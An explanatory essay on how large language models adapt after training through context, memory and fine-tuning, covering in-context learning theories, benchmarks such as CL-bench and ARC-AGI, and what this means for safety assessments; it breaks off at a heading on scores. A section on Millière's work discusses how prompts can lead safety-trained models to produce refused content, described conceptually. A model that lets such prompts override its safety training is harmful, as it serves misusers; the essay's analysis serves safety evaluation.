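# Do large language models have a malleable intelligence? How they adapt after training, and what this means for safety assessments

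## The fixed-model picture and what malleability would mean

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers and government institutes mostly assess a model's safety before release, treating its abilities as fixed. But the same model can behave quite differently at the end of a long conversation, when it has notes from the previous week to draw on, or after a few hours of extra training. Whether such a difference counts as a change in ability, and whether the earlier assessment is still reliable, depends on what changed and where.

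### From training to release

A model's behaviour comes from its weights, or parameters, the numbers (usually billions of them) that determine how it responds to any input. Training sets these numbers in stages. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and, after each batch of predictions, adjusts the weights slightly to make the words that actually came next more likely. This produces a base model, which has learned a great deal about language, facts and computer code but tends to continue a text rather than answer a question. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further, either on example answers to reproduce or by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they earn a reward. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by a team of over 30, improvements in capability increasingly come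 from work done after pretraining, though more computing power for pretraining still helps.

Then the developer freezes the weights and releases the model. After that, only the context changes from one use to the next. The context is all the text the model can read when it produces its next output, including standing instructions, any documents, and the conversation so far. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) reduces this life cycle to four steps: train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. After release, the developer improves the model in separate batches, collecting feedback and then fine-tuning, testing, and releasing a new version. Nobody talks to the model while it is being trained.

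This life cycle supports what might be called the fixed-capability picture. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) describes its core assumption as invariance over time and over users, meaning that a given input produces the same probability distribution of outputs this month and next, whichever customer enters it. The wording may still differ, because the program picks among likely continuations partly at random.

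The assumption made testing manageable. A safety institute tests a model and writes a report, and the public then gets the model that the report describes. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of biological weapons testing, in which experts press the model with increasingly sophisticated requests and measure how much dangerous information it provides. If the weights don't change, their finding holds until the next version. A second institute can repeat the measurement, and after an accident investigators can at least identify the version involved.

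Even a frozen model has no single true score, because results depend on how it is tested. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, treats a capability claim that omits the method used to elicit performance as a claim about one test configuration. It cites work by the evaluation group METR, which found that this method mattered much more than the model version on certain multi-step tasks. The fixed-model picture fits agents, which plan and carry out many steps on their own, even less well. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps the standard life-cycle stages for compatibility with existing standards, but acknowledges that agents blur the boundaries between stages and that testing before release predicts their behaviour poorly. Most benchmarks also pose independent tasks, which give an agent no chance to show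 that it improves with practice, so they measure what Asawa (2026), in *Beyond Static Intelligence*, calls static capability.

### Malleable intelligence in people

The word "malleable" comes from psychology, where it describes the view that experience can raise ability itself. *Explaining Individual Differences in Metacognitive Monitoring* distinguishes two beliefs people hold about intelligence, an entity theory, which says it is fixed, and an incremental theory, which says effort and learning increase it. Whether intelligence does increase is a separate question, and there is a good deal of evidence on it from schooling.

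The evidence relies on a distinction that the psychologist Raymond Cattell introduced in 1943. Crystallized intelligence is stored knowledge and practised skill, which vocabulary tests measure. Fluid intelligence is the capacity to solve unfamiliar problems. Cattell's former student John Horn illustrated the two with a puzzle. A hospital has 100 patients. An even number have one leg and wear one shoe. Half of the others wear two shoes, and the rest go barefoot. How many shoes are the patients wearing? A pupil who knows algebra can use crystallized intelligence to write an equation. A child who has never seen algebra may use fluid intelligence to notice that the two-legged patients also average one shoe each, so the answer is 100.

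School seems to raise scores on tests of both crystallized and fluid intelligence. Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022), in *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, studied 6,567 American children aged 9 to 11 and used the birthday cut-off for school entry, which puts children of almost the same age a full grade apart. A year of school added 0.22 standard deviations to crystallized intelligence and 0.14 to fluid intelligence, or about three and two IQ points. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* summarises a meta-analysis of 42 data sets and over 600,000 people that found a similar gain of about one to five points per extra year. The gain seems to shrink with age. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability* cites gains of 5.23 points for starting school a year earlier, 2.06 for an additional year of basic education and 1.20 for a year of higher education, and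 casts doubt on whether the last effect exists.

A higher score may still reflect better particular skills rather than higher general ability. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, followed 1,091 people, most of whom had taken an intelligence test in Scotland at age 11, and gave them ten more tests at about age 70. They compared three statistical models. In the first, education raised the general factor that all ten tests share; in the second, it raised that factor and some particular skills; in the third, it raised particular skills only. The skills-only model fitted best, but all three fitted well, and nobody had assigned these people to more or less schooling. Judd and colleagues, who had the stronger design, found a gain of about 0.14 standard deviations on a general factor in children still at school. So the question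 remains open for people, even after decades of work and with very large samples.

The parallel with language models is loose but useful. Pretraining gives them something like crystallized intelligence. ARC-AGI, a series of tests built from unfamiliar puzzles, is designed to test whether they also have fluid intelligence. A model would have malleable intelligence if experience after training raised its ability, and not just its score on the tasks it had practised.

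### What "the model adapted" can mean

Suppose a shop owner asks an assistant to tidy a list of addresses and gets back a chatty paragraph. She then pastes in one address formatted the way she wants, and the assistant formats the rest correctly. The model could already format addresses, but it did not do so by default. Bringing out such a capability is called elicitation.

Some weeks later, the assistant begins to guess a supplier's opening hours instead of admitting, as it used to, that it does not know them. It was already able to guess, so the change is in a propensity, meaning something the model tends to do, such as refusing, flattering or cutting corners.

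Now suppose that the shop's stock system runs on a private query language, with no public documentation. However the owner words her request, the assistant cannot write a working query. After further training on several thousand worked examples, it can. This is a capability gain: an ability that was absent before and that no reasonable prompt would have brought out. (A prompt that contained the whole manual would be a poor test of what the model had before, since it would supply the missing information.)

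From the outside these can look alike, and elicitation and capability gain are the hardest pair to separate. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose to look at what the model could already produce if someone let it try often enough. Their argument starts from the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models, which rewards good answers but penalises the model for straying from its earlier self. The best distribution it can reach is

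q(y) ∝ p₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

where p₀(y) is the old probability of answer y, R(y) is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Training of this kind multiplies odds that already exist. Take a right answer that the old model gives once in 1,000 tries and a wrong one that it gives 500 times in 1,000. With a reward of 1 for the right answer, 0 for the wrong one, and β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds between them by e¹⁰, about 22,000, and the right answer ends up 44 times as likely as the wrong one. A benchmark would record a leap. Yet anyone who had sampled the old model 5,000 times would almost certainly have seen the right answer.

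Other behaviours require a chain of unlikely steps, which Li and Liu call a barrier. If a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right a tenth of the time, it succeeds once in ten billion attempts, so no realistic amount of sampling will show a success. Li and Liu say that training creates a capability when it gets a model past a barrier, whether by rewarding intermediate steps, adding search or tools, or supplying new information.

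Li and Liu accept that what a model can reach depends on how many tries it gets. The weak point of their argument is that the line between eliciting a capability and creating one therefore moves with the money available. For a safety assessment, the relevant budget is presumably that of the most determined likely misuser, which is hard to know. A model with a large budget can also find short answers by luck. Li and Liu's position paper reports no experiments of its own.

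Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, come at the same problem through the training data. They point out that a latent ability and an absent one can start from identical scores, and that both can improve with more examples. Their measure adds up how badly the model predicts each training example before it trains on that example, then subtracts what the finished model's average error on fresh examples would come to over the same number:

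EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L(test)

Here ℓ is the error on example i, computed with the weights θ from just before training on that example, and n is the number of examples. The remainder, in bits, estimates how much reusable information training has stored in the weights. With random labels, the remainder is zero however long training runs.

If the ability is latent, very few examples may be enough, because they only need to show which of several known tasks the user wants. For instance, the right response to "What is 2 + 2?" could be "4" or "a simple addition problem", and one example shows which is wanted. If the ability is new and has many parts, each further example tends to help more than the last until the model has seen all the parts. If a task has 100 separate concepts that appear at random, it takes about 520 examples on average for every concept to appear at least once. Donoway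 and colleagues warn that learning the answer format produces a separate early burst of improvement, so they recommend scoring only the answer. They illustrate these points with toy models and leave the measurements to a companion paper.

A change of propensity calls for a different kind of test. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) start from the premise that more capability never hurts performance, whereas a propensity can be too strong or too weak. For example, a model might have to choose between a sure $10, an even chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so an over-cautious model takes the first, a reckless one takes the last, and only a model with a moderate appetite for risk makes the best choice. The researchers used easy questions so that a wrong answer would reflect propensity rather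 than a lack of skill. They could measure the shift when they pushed six families of models towards one extreme or the other, and the propensity they estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks. Propensity and capability together predicted behaviour better than either did alone.

If a model's behavior changes on tasks it could do both before and after, the likely explanation is a change in propensity. For safety, the most important confusion is mistaking unwillingness for inability. A model that knows the answer to a dangerous question but refuses to give it scores the same as one that doesn't know, and it becomes dangerous when it stops refusing.

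### Where the change sits

Each case also raises the question of where the adaptation is. Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish three levels of what they call continual learning, meaning adaptation after release. The levels differ in practical ways.

| Where the change sits | How long it lasts | Who can inspect it | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Until the session ends | Anyone with access to the conversation and its instructions | Start a new session |
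| External store (notes, saved memories, documents) | Across sessions, until someone edits or deletes it | Anyone with access to the store, often as plain text | Delete or correct the entry |
| Weights | Across sessions, until further training or a replacement | Only those who hold the weights, and only as numbers | Restore an earlier copy; no reliable way to remove one learned pattern |

An ordinary chat with several turns already involves the first level, and the memory features of chatbots involve the second. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe changes to the weights after release as an area of active research. They write the system's output to an input x as a draw from p(· | z, x), where z is an internal state that holds the effects of past experience. z is fixed in a frozen system but changes in the others, so two copies of one product can come to behave differently because they have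 served different people.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative uses a narrower definition of continual learning that counts only changes to the weights. The last column of the table shows why. An operator can delete a harmful document, but a harmful pattern in the weights has no specific location to delete it from. The training that taught a model to refuse certain requests is also stored in the same weights that later learning alters, with no protected area of its own. An operator can go back to a saved copy, but the model then loses everything useful it has learned since.

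Pacchiardi and colleagues leave out one-off fine-tuning by a user and new releases by a developer, since neither is continuous or automatic. Both still change the weights, though, and these changes are just as hard to identify.

Where a change is stored does not determine what kind of change it is. A long conversation can weaken a model's refusals without changing its weights, and expensive retraining may only bring out an ability that a better prompt would have revealed. A patient evaluator can in principle find such a latent ability before release, but cannot examine notes or weight changes that come from a customer's later use, because they do not exist yet. This is why Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to study how a system changes as well as how it starts out.

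## Few-shot prompting: what a model learns from its context

A language model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning, meaning that context alone changes how a model performs a task, while its weights stay fixed. It drew wide attention when *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. Researchers still disagree about how much a model learns from such examples and how much it already knew.

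### GPT-3

Before GPT-3, getting the best results on a language task usually meant fine-tuning a separate model for it. Brown and colleagues instead described the task in GPT-3's prompt, without fine-tuning the model. A few-shot prompt for translation, for instance, lists some English sentences with their French versions and ends with an English sentence to translate. A zero-shot prompt contains the instruction but no examples.

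GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any comparable earlier model. With a few examples in its prompt, it did well at translation, answering questions and filling gaps in text. It could also unscramble words, use a made-up word in a sentence and do three-digit arithmetic, though it struggled on some datasets. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) shows that, on average across 42 benchmarks, larger versions of GPT-3 were more accurate with or without examples, but accuracy rose faster with size when the prompt contained several examples. GPT-2, which was over 100 times smaller, had shown little of this behaviour. On some tasks GPT-3 beat models that had trained on far more examples of the task, though not on the language benchmarks SuperGLUE and SQuAD2.

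Larger models benefit more from examples. This may be because their pretraining covered more kinds of task, so a few examples are enough to show which one the user wants. In that case, a prompt only elicits abilities the model already has. Or larger models may be better at working out a new rule from the prompt, in which case what a model can do depends partly on what its users show it.

### Recognising a known task

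Sang Michael Xie and colleagues gave the first explanation a mathematical form in 2022. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) describes the line of theory that followed. It treats the examples as evidence about which task produced the prompt, and the model as carrying out Bayesian inference, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence. If D stands for the examples (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, the probability of task τ becomes

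p(τ | D) ∝ p(τ) · Π p(yᵢ | xᵢ, τ)

Here p(τ) is the prior, which reflects how common the task was in pretraining, and the product measures how well the task explains the examples. The model then answers a new question x by averaging over tasks:

p(y | x, D) = Σ p(y | x, τ) · p(τ | D)

Suppose a prompt contains film reviews with the labels swapped, so that glowing reviews are labelled "negative" and scathing ones "positive". The model has two candidate tasks, normal labelling and flipped labelling. Normal labelling was far more common in pretraining, so the prior odds are 99 to 1 in its favour. With some noise in the labels, a flipped example has a 95% chance of appearing under the flipped task and a 5% chance under the normal one. Each flipped example is therefore 19 times more likely under the flipped task, and divides the odds in favour of normal labelling by 19.

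| Flipped examples in the prompt | Odds | Chance that the next label is flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 to 1 for normal | 6% |
| 1 | 5.2 to 1 for normal | 20% |
| 2 | 3.6 to 1 for flipped | 76% |
| 3 | 69 to 1 for flipped | 94% |

Two examples reverse the odds, and the model's behaviour shifts abruptly although its weights have not changed. A stronger prior delays the reversal less than one might expect. Even if the prior odds were a million to one, five examples would be enough to reverse them.

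A prior of zero, however, stays zero no matter how many times it is multiplied by 19. On this account, no prompt can make a model select a task that had no probability in pretraining. But *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* adds that a model may still carry out such a task by chaining together smaller tasks it knows, roughly as an agent does when it plans a long piece of work. So even if examples only ever select from a fixed stock of skills, a model may be able to do a very large number of things by combining them.

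### Fitting a new rule

The rival account is based on gradient descent, the procedure that sets a model's weights in training. Gradient descent repeatedly works out which small change to the weights would reduce the current error fastest, then makes that change. Several groups, including Ekin Akyürek and colleagues and Johannes von Oswald and colleagues, proposed that a model can imitate this procedure on the examples in its prompt. It would do this within the forward pass, the calculations that turn a context into a prediction, by adjusting temporary quantities without changing the stored weights.

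Take the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), which follow the rule y = 2x. The learner knows only that the rule has the form y = wx and must find w. Half the sum of squared errors serves as the measure of error, and each step changes w by

w ← w − η · Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) · xᵢ

where η is the step size, here 0.1. At w = 0 the predictions are both 0, so the errors are −2 and −4. Multiplying each by its input gives −2 and −8, which sum to −10, and w rises to 1.0. Now the errors are −1 and −2, the products −1 and −4, and the sum −5, so w rises to 1.5. A third step takes it to 1.75, and further steps bring it ever closer to 2. Asked about x = 3, the learner would answer 3 after one step, 4.5 after two and 5.25 after three, on its way to the right answer of 6.

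Language models can plausibly do something like this through attention, which combines information from different parts of the context. Starting from w = 0, a single step gives w = η · Σ xᵢyᵢ, so the prediction for a new input x is η · Σ yᵢ(xᵢ · x). The learner compares the new input with each earlier one and adds up the earlier answers, weighted by how well the inputs match. Attention computes sums of the same kind. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, write out the prediction of a simplified attention layer, and this sum is one of its main terms. One layer can therefore take one step, and a stack of layers could take several.

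Most of the evidence comes from small networks trained on problems much like this one, and it is unclear how far it carries over to a commercial model reading ordinary prose. The two accounts are also closer than they look. Suppose the candidate tasks are all the lines y = wx, with a bell-shaped prior centred on w = 0. Bayesian inference then gives an average estimate of

w = Σ xᵢyᵢ / (Σ xᵢ² + λ)

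where λ grows with the noise in the data and shrinks as the prior widens. For the two pairs above and λ = 1, that is 10/6, or about 1.67. Statisticians know the formula as ridge regression, an ordinary way of fitting a line. Recognising one task among infinitely many is, in this case, the same thing as fitting a rule. The disagreement that remains is about how wide a range of tasks a real model covers, and whether the range extends beyond what it met in pretraining.

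### Experiments with wrong labels

Early studies used wrong examples to test whether models learn the link between inputs and labels from their prompts. In 2022, Sewon Min and colleagues replaced the correct labels in few-shot prompts with random ones and found that accuracy barely fell. A model learning the link from its prompt should have done much worse. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) cite this result in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* as a sign that in-context learning can be too robust. In 2023, Jerry Wei and colleagues reported that larger models followed consistently flipped labels, while smaller ones largely kept to the labels' usual meanings.

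The film-review example can account for both results, although the first seems at first to favour recognition and the second learning. With random labels, about half the examples point each way, so the factors of 19 roughly cancel and the odds stay near 99 to 1 for normal labelling. With flipped labels, the factors all shift the odds towards flipped labelling. Neither experiment rules out either account, and both used models that are now several generations old.

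Many researchers no longer treat task recognition and task learning as alternatives. *AudioICL-Bench* (2026), a test for models that process sound, summarises earlier findings that task recognition levels off quickly, while task learning appears only in larger models and keeps improving with more examples. It also notes that most reported successes with audio involved familiar tasks, such as transcribing speech or identifying a language, so task recognition alone could explain them.

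Studies of models' internal workings support the idea of a mixture. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reports two mechanisms in small networks built on the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. One is a kind of induction head, a component that uses what followed similar items earlier in the context to predict what comes next. The other recognises the task by condensing the context into a summary of it. This second mechanism can generalise even to tasks that were not in the training, if the network is large enough and its training was varied enough.

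Li and colleagues looked for such summaries in Google's open Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. They ran a model on a prompt with several examples, recorded its internal activity just before the answer, and inserted the recording into a second run whose prompt had no examples. The model then often performed the task anyway. On 12 of 14 simple tasks, recordings from prompts with more examples worked better. The exceptions were two counting tasks, where the recording recovered less than half the accuracy that the model achieved with 32 examples in its prompt. Some of what a model learns from its prompt therefore fits into a compact summary that can be moved to another run, but tasks that involve keeping track of something seem to need more.

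### How pretraining limits what a prompt can teach

If pretraining prepares a model to learn from prompts, it should prepare it better for some tasks than for others. Letey and colleagues worked out exactly how much better in a case simple enough to solve on paper. Each prompt contains input–output pairs that follow a hidden linear rule, like y = 2x but with many inputs at once. The rules vary more in some directions than in others, and the pattern of variation in pretraining can differ from the pattern in the test. The expected error has two parts:

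error = e_scalar + ⟨C_test, K⟩

The first part does not depend on which directions the test rules vary in. In the second part, C_test describes how the test rules vary. K comes from the pretraining rules and is large in directions where those rules varied little. In a simplified version of the measure, if the pretraining rules varied four times as much in one direction as in another, test-rule variation in the less varied direction counts four times as heavily against the model.

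The formula applies to a simplified network, so Letey and colleagues trained a more realistic two-layer transformer on the same kind of problem. Their measure ranked the test conditions by difficulty almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.99, compared with only 0.39 for an existing measure of similarity.

Two of their results are counterintuitive. First, adding more distinct tasks to pretraining lowers the test error when the test resembles pretraining, but can raise it when the match is poor. Second, when there are few pretraining tasks, concentrating them in fewer directions than the test covers can work better than matching the test's mix of tasks exactly, because the network learns those few directions well instead of learning many badly. This advantage fades as the number of tasks grows.

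These formulas don't apply directly to a commercial model, because nobody can write down the "directions" in which legal questions or programming jobs vary. But they suggest that a model's success at learning one unfamiliar task from a prompt is weak evidence that it will learn the next.

### Copying and composing

Accuracy rarely reveals how a model used its examples, because copying and understanding often lead to the same answer. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, devised a puzzle in which they lead to different answers. The prompt introduces an invented language in which "small" adds the ending -il to a word, "big" adds -or, "one" adds -um and "many" adds -nak. It shows the combinations "small one", "small many" and "big one", the last with the example zud-or-um. The model must then form "big many" of a new word, wug. A model that applies the definitions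 answers wug-or-nak, while one that copies the closest example answers wug-or-um. The words and endings change with every prompt, so a memorised answer doesn't help.

The researchers gave the puzzle to 17 open models with between about 400 million and 13 billion parameters, and compared the probabilities each assigned to the two answers. Six models gave the copy a much higher probability, eight did the same for the correct form, and three fell in between. The six that favored the copy wrote the correct form unaided on at most 5% of prompts, compared with 30% to 93% for the eight that favored the correct form. Size did not explain the split. Pythia-12B, an older research model, gave the copy 80% of the two answers' combined probability, while Qwen3-1.7B, with about a seventh of the parameters, gave it 9%.

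Copies of one model, OLMo-2-7B, saved during pretraining show that it developed this skill in stages. At first, the closest example had the most influence on the answer. Somewhere between 336 billion and 630 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text, the word "many" in the question became more influential than the example. But the model did no better than chance at picking the correct form out of four until about 1.5 trillion tokens, and it could not reliably write the form out until much later. An evaluator who measured only accuracy would have seen no sign of the skill for at least the first trillion tokens.

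Yang and colleagues then tried to teach the skill. Blocking the parts of a small model that favoured copying did not produce the right answer, which suggests that the model lacked the ability to construct it, rather than having an ability that copying suppressed. But when documents containing definitions of endings followed by questions about them made up 3% of further training, a model with 1.7 billion parameters went from copying to composing within 50 million tokens. The skill carried over to versions of the puzzle with arbitrary codes and with real Quechua word endings, but larger models given similar training showed no general gain on other tests of composition. Different exercises, in which the model had to use labels defined in the prompt, raised accuracy by about 17 percentage points on two unseen classification tests but did not improve performance on the puzzle.

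On this evidence, in-context learning is a set of separate skills, and training can strengthen each one without much affecting the others. The largest models in the study are small by commercial standards, and bigger ones may generalise better from such training.

### New knowledge in the prompt

Users often give a model far more than a handful of examples, pasting in manuals, contracts and data it has never seen. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), from Tencent and Fudan University, built CL-bench to test whether models can learn from such material. The benchmark has 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks. Experts invented much of the content, such as the legal system of a fictional country or a new programming language. For the rest, they altered existing material or chose obscure sources. Preparing one context with its tasks took about 20 hours. Without the context, a model solved fewer than 1% of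 the tasks, so its successes with the context must depend on what it has just read.

The ten models in the study, all from 2025, solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. GPT-5.1 did best at 23.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 at 21.1%. GPT-5.2, although newer, reached only 18.1%. Models were better at applying rules stated in the text than at discovering patterns in data, where they averaged 11.8%.

These scores probably understate the quality of the answers, because an answer counts only if it meets all of a task's yes-or-no criteria, and each task has 16.6 on average. A model that met each criterion 92% of the time, independently of the others, would solve only about a quarter of the tasks. Still, the mistakes were not trivial. GPT-5.1 ignored relevant material in the context in 55% of its failures and misapplied it in 62% (many involved both). In one task, a user demanded an urgent drone delivery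 and told the model to skip the safety checks with a command that did not exist. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the command, but its alternative left out the airspace clearance request that the manual required.

*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) found that models can take in information from their context but struggle to use it. In its adaptive world modelling task, 16 or 25 ordinary words stand for places on a grid or along a line. The model is never shown the map. For the grids, it reads a long random walk in which each word names a place next to the previous one, and for the lines, it reads pairs of neighbours. It then gets a few examples of a rule, such as that each word leads to the word two places below it, and has to apply the rule to another word.

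The researchers inspected the internal workings of four open models and found that they did form something like the map. Words for neighbouring places came to have similar internal representations. But the models made poor use of it. Their best grid results were around 40%, on the 4-by-4 version. For rules that move only one place, that is little better than choosing at random among the neighbours seen in the walk, which would score 33% on that grid and 53% on the 16-word line. When the prompt listed every word's coordinates, some of the models scored above 75%, so they could work out the rule. Lepori and colleagues call the hidden map "inert", meaning that it is present in the model but unavailable for the task.

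GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which write out their reasoning before they answer, did better on the lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on the grids. Gemini 2.5 Pro had no trouble when given the coordinates, and hints about the shape of the map also helped the reasoning models. Later models may well do better on this task and on CL-bench.

The grid task shows that a safety assessment can underestimate a model if it relies on one prompt, because the model may succeed with another that merely describes the situation more clearly. CL-bench raises a separate concern about the material users supply. If a model can't answer an assessor's dangerous technical questions, that result applies only to the model on its own. A user who already has a specialist manual may get useful help from the same model, with the same weights, and an assessor can only discover this by testing with material that such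 a user might plausibly have. Notes that an agent saves and reads back later can have the same effect, since they also reach the model as text in its context.

### Millière's argument about safety training

In-context learning can change propensities as well as performance. Researchers have repeatedly found prompts that lead safety-trained models to produce content they would normally refuse. In *The Alignment Problem in Context*, the philosopher Raphaël Millière (2023) argues that this weakness comes from the same ability that makes language models useful, an explanation that makes the problem look very hard to solve.

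Millière argues that safety training makes refusals more likely but leaves the abilities a model acquired in pretraining in its weights. If reading a prompt works like a brief, temporary round of fine-tuning, as the gradient-descent account holds, then a prompt can undo in one session what safety training put in. A developer could prevent this by making the model less responsive to its context, but users value the model because it responds to whatever instructions and examples they give it. Longer context windows make this trade-off harder, since they leave more room for both helpful and harmful material. For regulation, Millière concludes that keeping a model's weights secret gives limited protection against misuse when anyone can send it prompts.

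The second step is the weakest, and Millière acknowledges that much of the research behind it uses toy models and simplifying assumptions. But the argument doesn't really depend on this step. On the Bayesian account, safety training lowers the prior probability of harmful behaviour without reducing it to zero, so some context could outweigh the prior. Either way, the conclusion depends on safety training making harmful behaviour unlikely rather than impossible, which seems right for current methods.

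It is less clear that safety and usefulness must trade off. The argument that they must treats responsiveness to context as a single quantity that a developer can only turn up or down. Yang and colleagues found several skills that training can change separately, and their 3% of practice documents changed which part of the prompt controlled the answer but barely affected how well the model predicted ordinary text. A developer might similarly train a model to give its standing rules more weight than a user's demands and still let it learn new tasks. Gemini 3 Pro did both, in a small way, when it refused to use the invented drone command. But the skills that Yang and colleagues taught mostly stayed close to what the model had practised. If safety training is equally narrow, it will hold in familiar situations and fail in strange ones, as Millière predicts.

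Millière (2025), in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, puts more weight than he did in 2023 on conflicts between the norms that developers train into a model, which usually include being helpful, honest and harmless. People can stop and think about which norm matters more in a given case, but he argues that language models have only shallow dispositions that a clever prompt can set against one another, and that models that reason at length before answering still have this problem. This diagnosis is in one respect more hopeful than the 2023 one, because better judgement about conflicting norms would make a model safer without making it worse at learning from its context. On the 2023 account, almost any fix would make the model less useful.

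Newer models that follow their rules more reliably than GPT-4 did in 2023 would not by themselves refute either version. Under the 2023 argument, models can become safer, but they will then be less adaptable. Evidence against it would be a series of models that became much harder to persuade to break their rules while their scores on tests such as CL-bench stayed level or rose. Even then, an assessor would have to measure how reliably the models followed their rules across long and unusual contexts.

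## ARC-AGI: testing models on puzzles they have not seen

Testing whether a model can learn requires tasks it has not already learned, and these are hard to find for a system trained on much of the internet. ARC-AGI is the best-known attempt to supply them. François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, introduced the first version in 2019 and now develops the series with the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit he co-founded in 2024. Each puzzle has its own rule, which the test-taker must work out on the spot. The best models' scores rose from almost zero to almost full marks in about eighteen months on the second version and in about six months on the third.

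### Chollet's definition of intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can buy skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. A program that beats every human at Go may be useless at draughts. He proposed to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew beforehand and how much practice it had. Without the terms that weight different tasks and courses of training, his formula comes to

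intelligence ≈ average over tasks of GD / (P + E)

GD is generalisation difficulty, or how much the task differs from what the system has already seen. P is the relevant knowledge it starts with, and E is the information it gains from practice. Suppose two people learn an unfamiliar card game to the same standard, one in 5 rounds and the other in 500. If they started with the same knowledge, the first seems far more intelligent, but if she had already read a strategy guide worth 495 rounds of practice, they are equally intelligent by this measure.

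Language models are trained on a great deal of text that can help with a task. All of it belongs in the denominator of Chollet's formula, so a higher score can mean that a model learns better or only that it was better prepared. Nobody can calculate P (prior knowledge) for a commercial model, because Chollet defines these quantities by the length of the shortest program that would do a given job, and no general method can find that length. The tests therefore try to keep P and E (experience) small. They rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist or that a shape has an inside, and they give very little practice.

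### A grid puzzle

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, which followed in March 2025, consist of coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and then a new "before" grid for the test-taker to complete. A model receives the colours as digits. In this small example, modelled on one of the public puzzles, 0 is black, 3 is green and 4 is yellow:

```
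before                 after
0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0
0 3 3 3 0 3 3 3 0      0 3 3 3 0 3 3 3 0
0 3 0 3 0 3 0 0 0      0 3 4 3 0 3 0 0 0
0 3 3 3 0 3 3 3 0      0 3 3 3 0 3 3 3 0
0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0
```

One cell has turned yellow. The rule "fill whatever green completely encloses" explains both shapes, whereas "colour the middle of each green shape" fails on the right-hand one, which has a gap in its side. The test-taker must then apply the first rule to a larger grid with more irregular outlines and get every cell right. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people need about 30 seconds on average for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 for one from ARC-AGI-2, where several rules may interact.

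### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the worked examples with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal, so the player has to work them out by trying things.

In the game s5i5, coloured mechanisms lengthen, shorten or rotate when the player clicks in the right places. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reproduces notes that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model released in September 2026, kept as it played. Late in the game, the model noted that clicking one position shortened the mechanism with colour number 9, clicking another rotated something, and clicking a third lengthened number 14. It also listed the current length of each mechanism and planned to extend number 8 to length 3, retract number 10 to 2, then shorten number 8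 to 1. The model had worked out how to describe the game in terms of lengths and rotations from grids of colour numbers and the effects of its clicks.

The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels require players to combine what they learned in earlier ones. The game tu93 begins as a maze, then adds guards and moving patrols. In a separate trial, GPT-6 Astra was allowed to write and run code. It first built a maze solver, then programs for combat and for predicting the patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what happened.

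The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If a typical successful human finishes a level in h actions and the model takes a, the level earns

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

Because the score squares the ratio of human to model actions, a model that takes ten times as many actions as a person on a level gets 1% for it. Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15. If people need 20 actions on every level of that game, a model that completes the first two levels in 20 actions each and the next two in 40 each, but never finishes the fifth, scores (1 + 2 + 0.75 + 1)/15, or 32%.

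The score counts only actions in the game, and a model may think for any length of time between them. It therefore measures how much experience a model needs, but is a poor guide to how much computing it uses. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost about $340 a game, compared with roughly $13 for a human tester.

The human comparison also needs care, because ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve every game means only that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished all its levels. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

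### The scores

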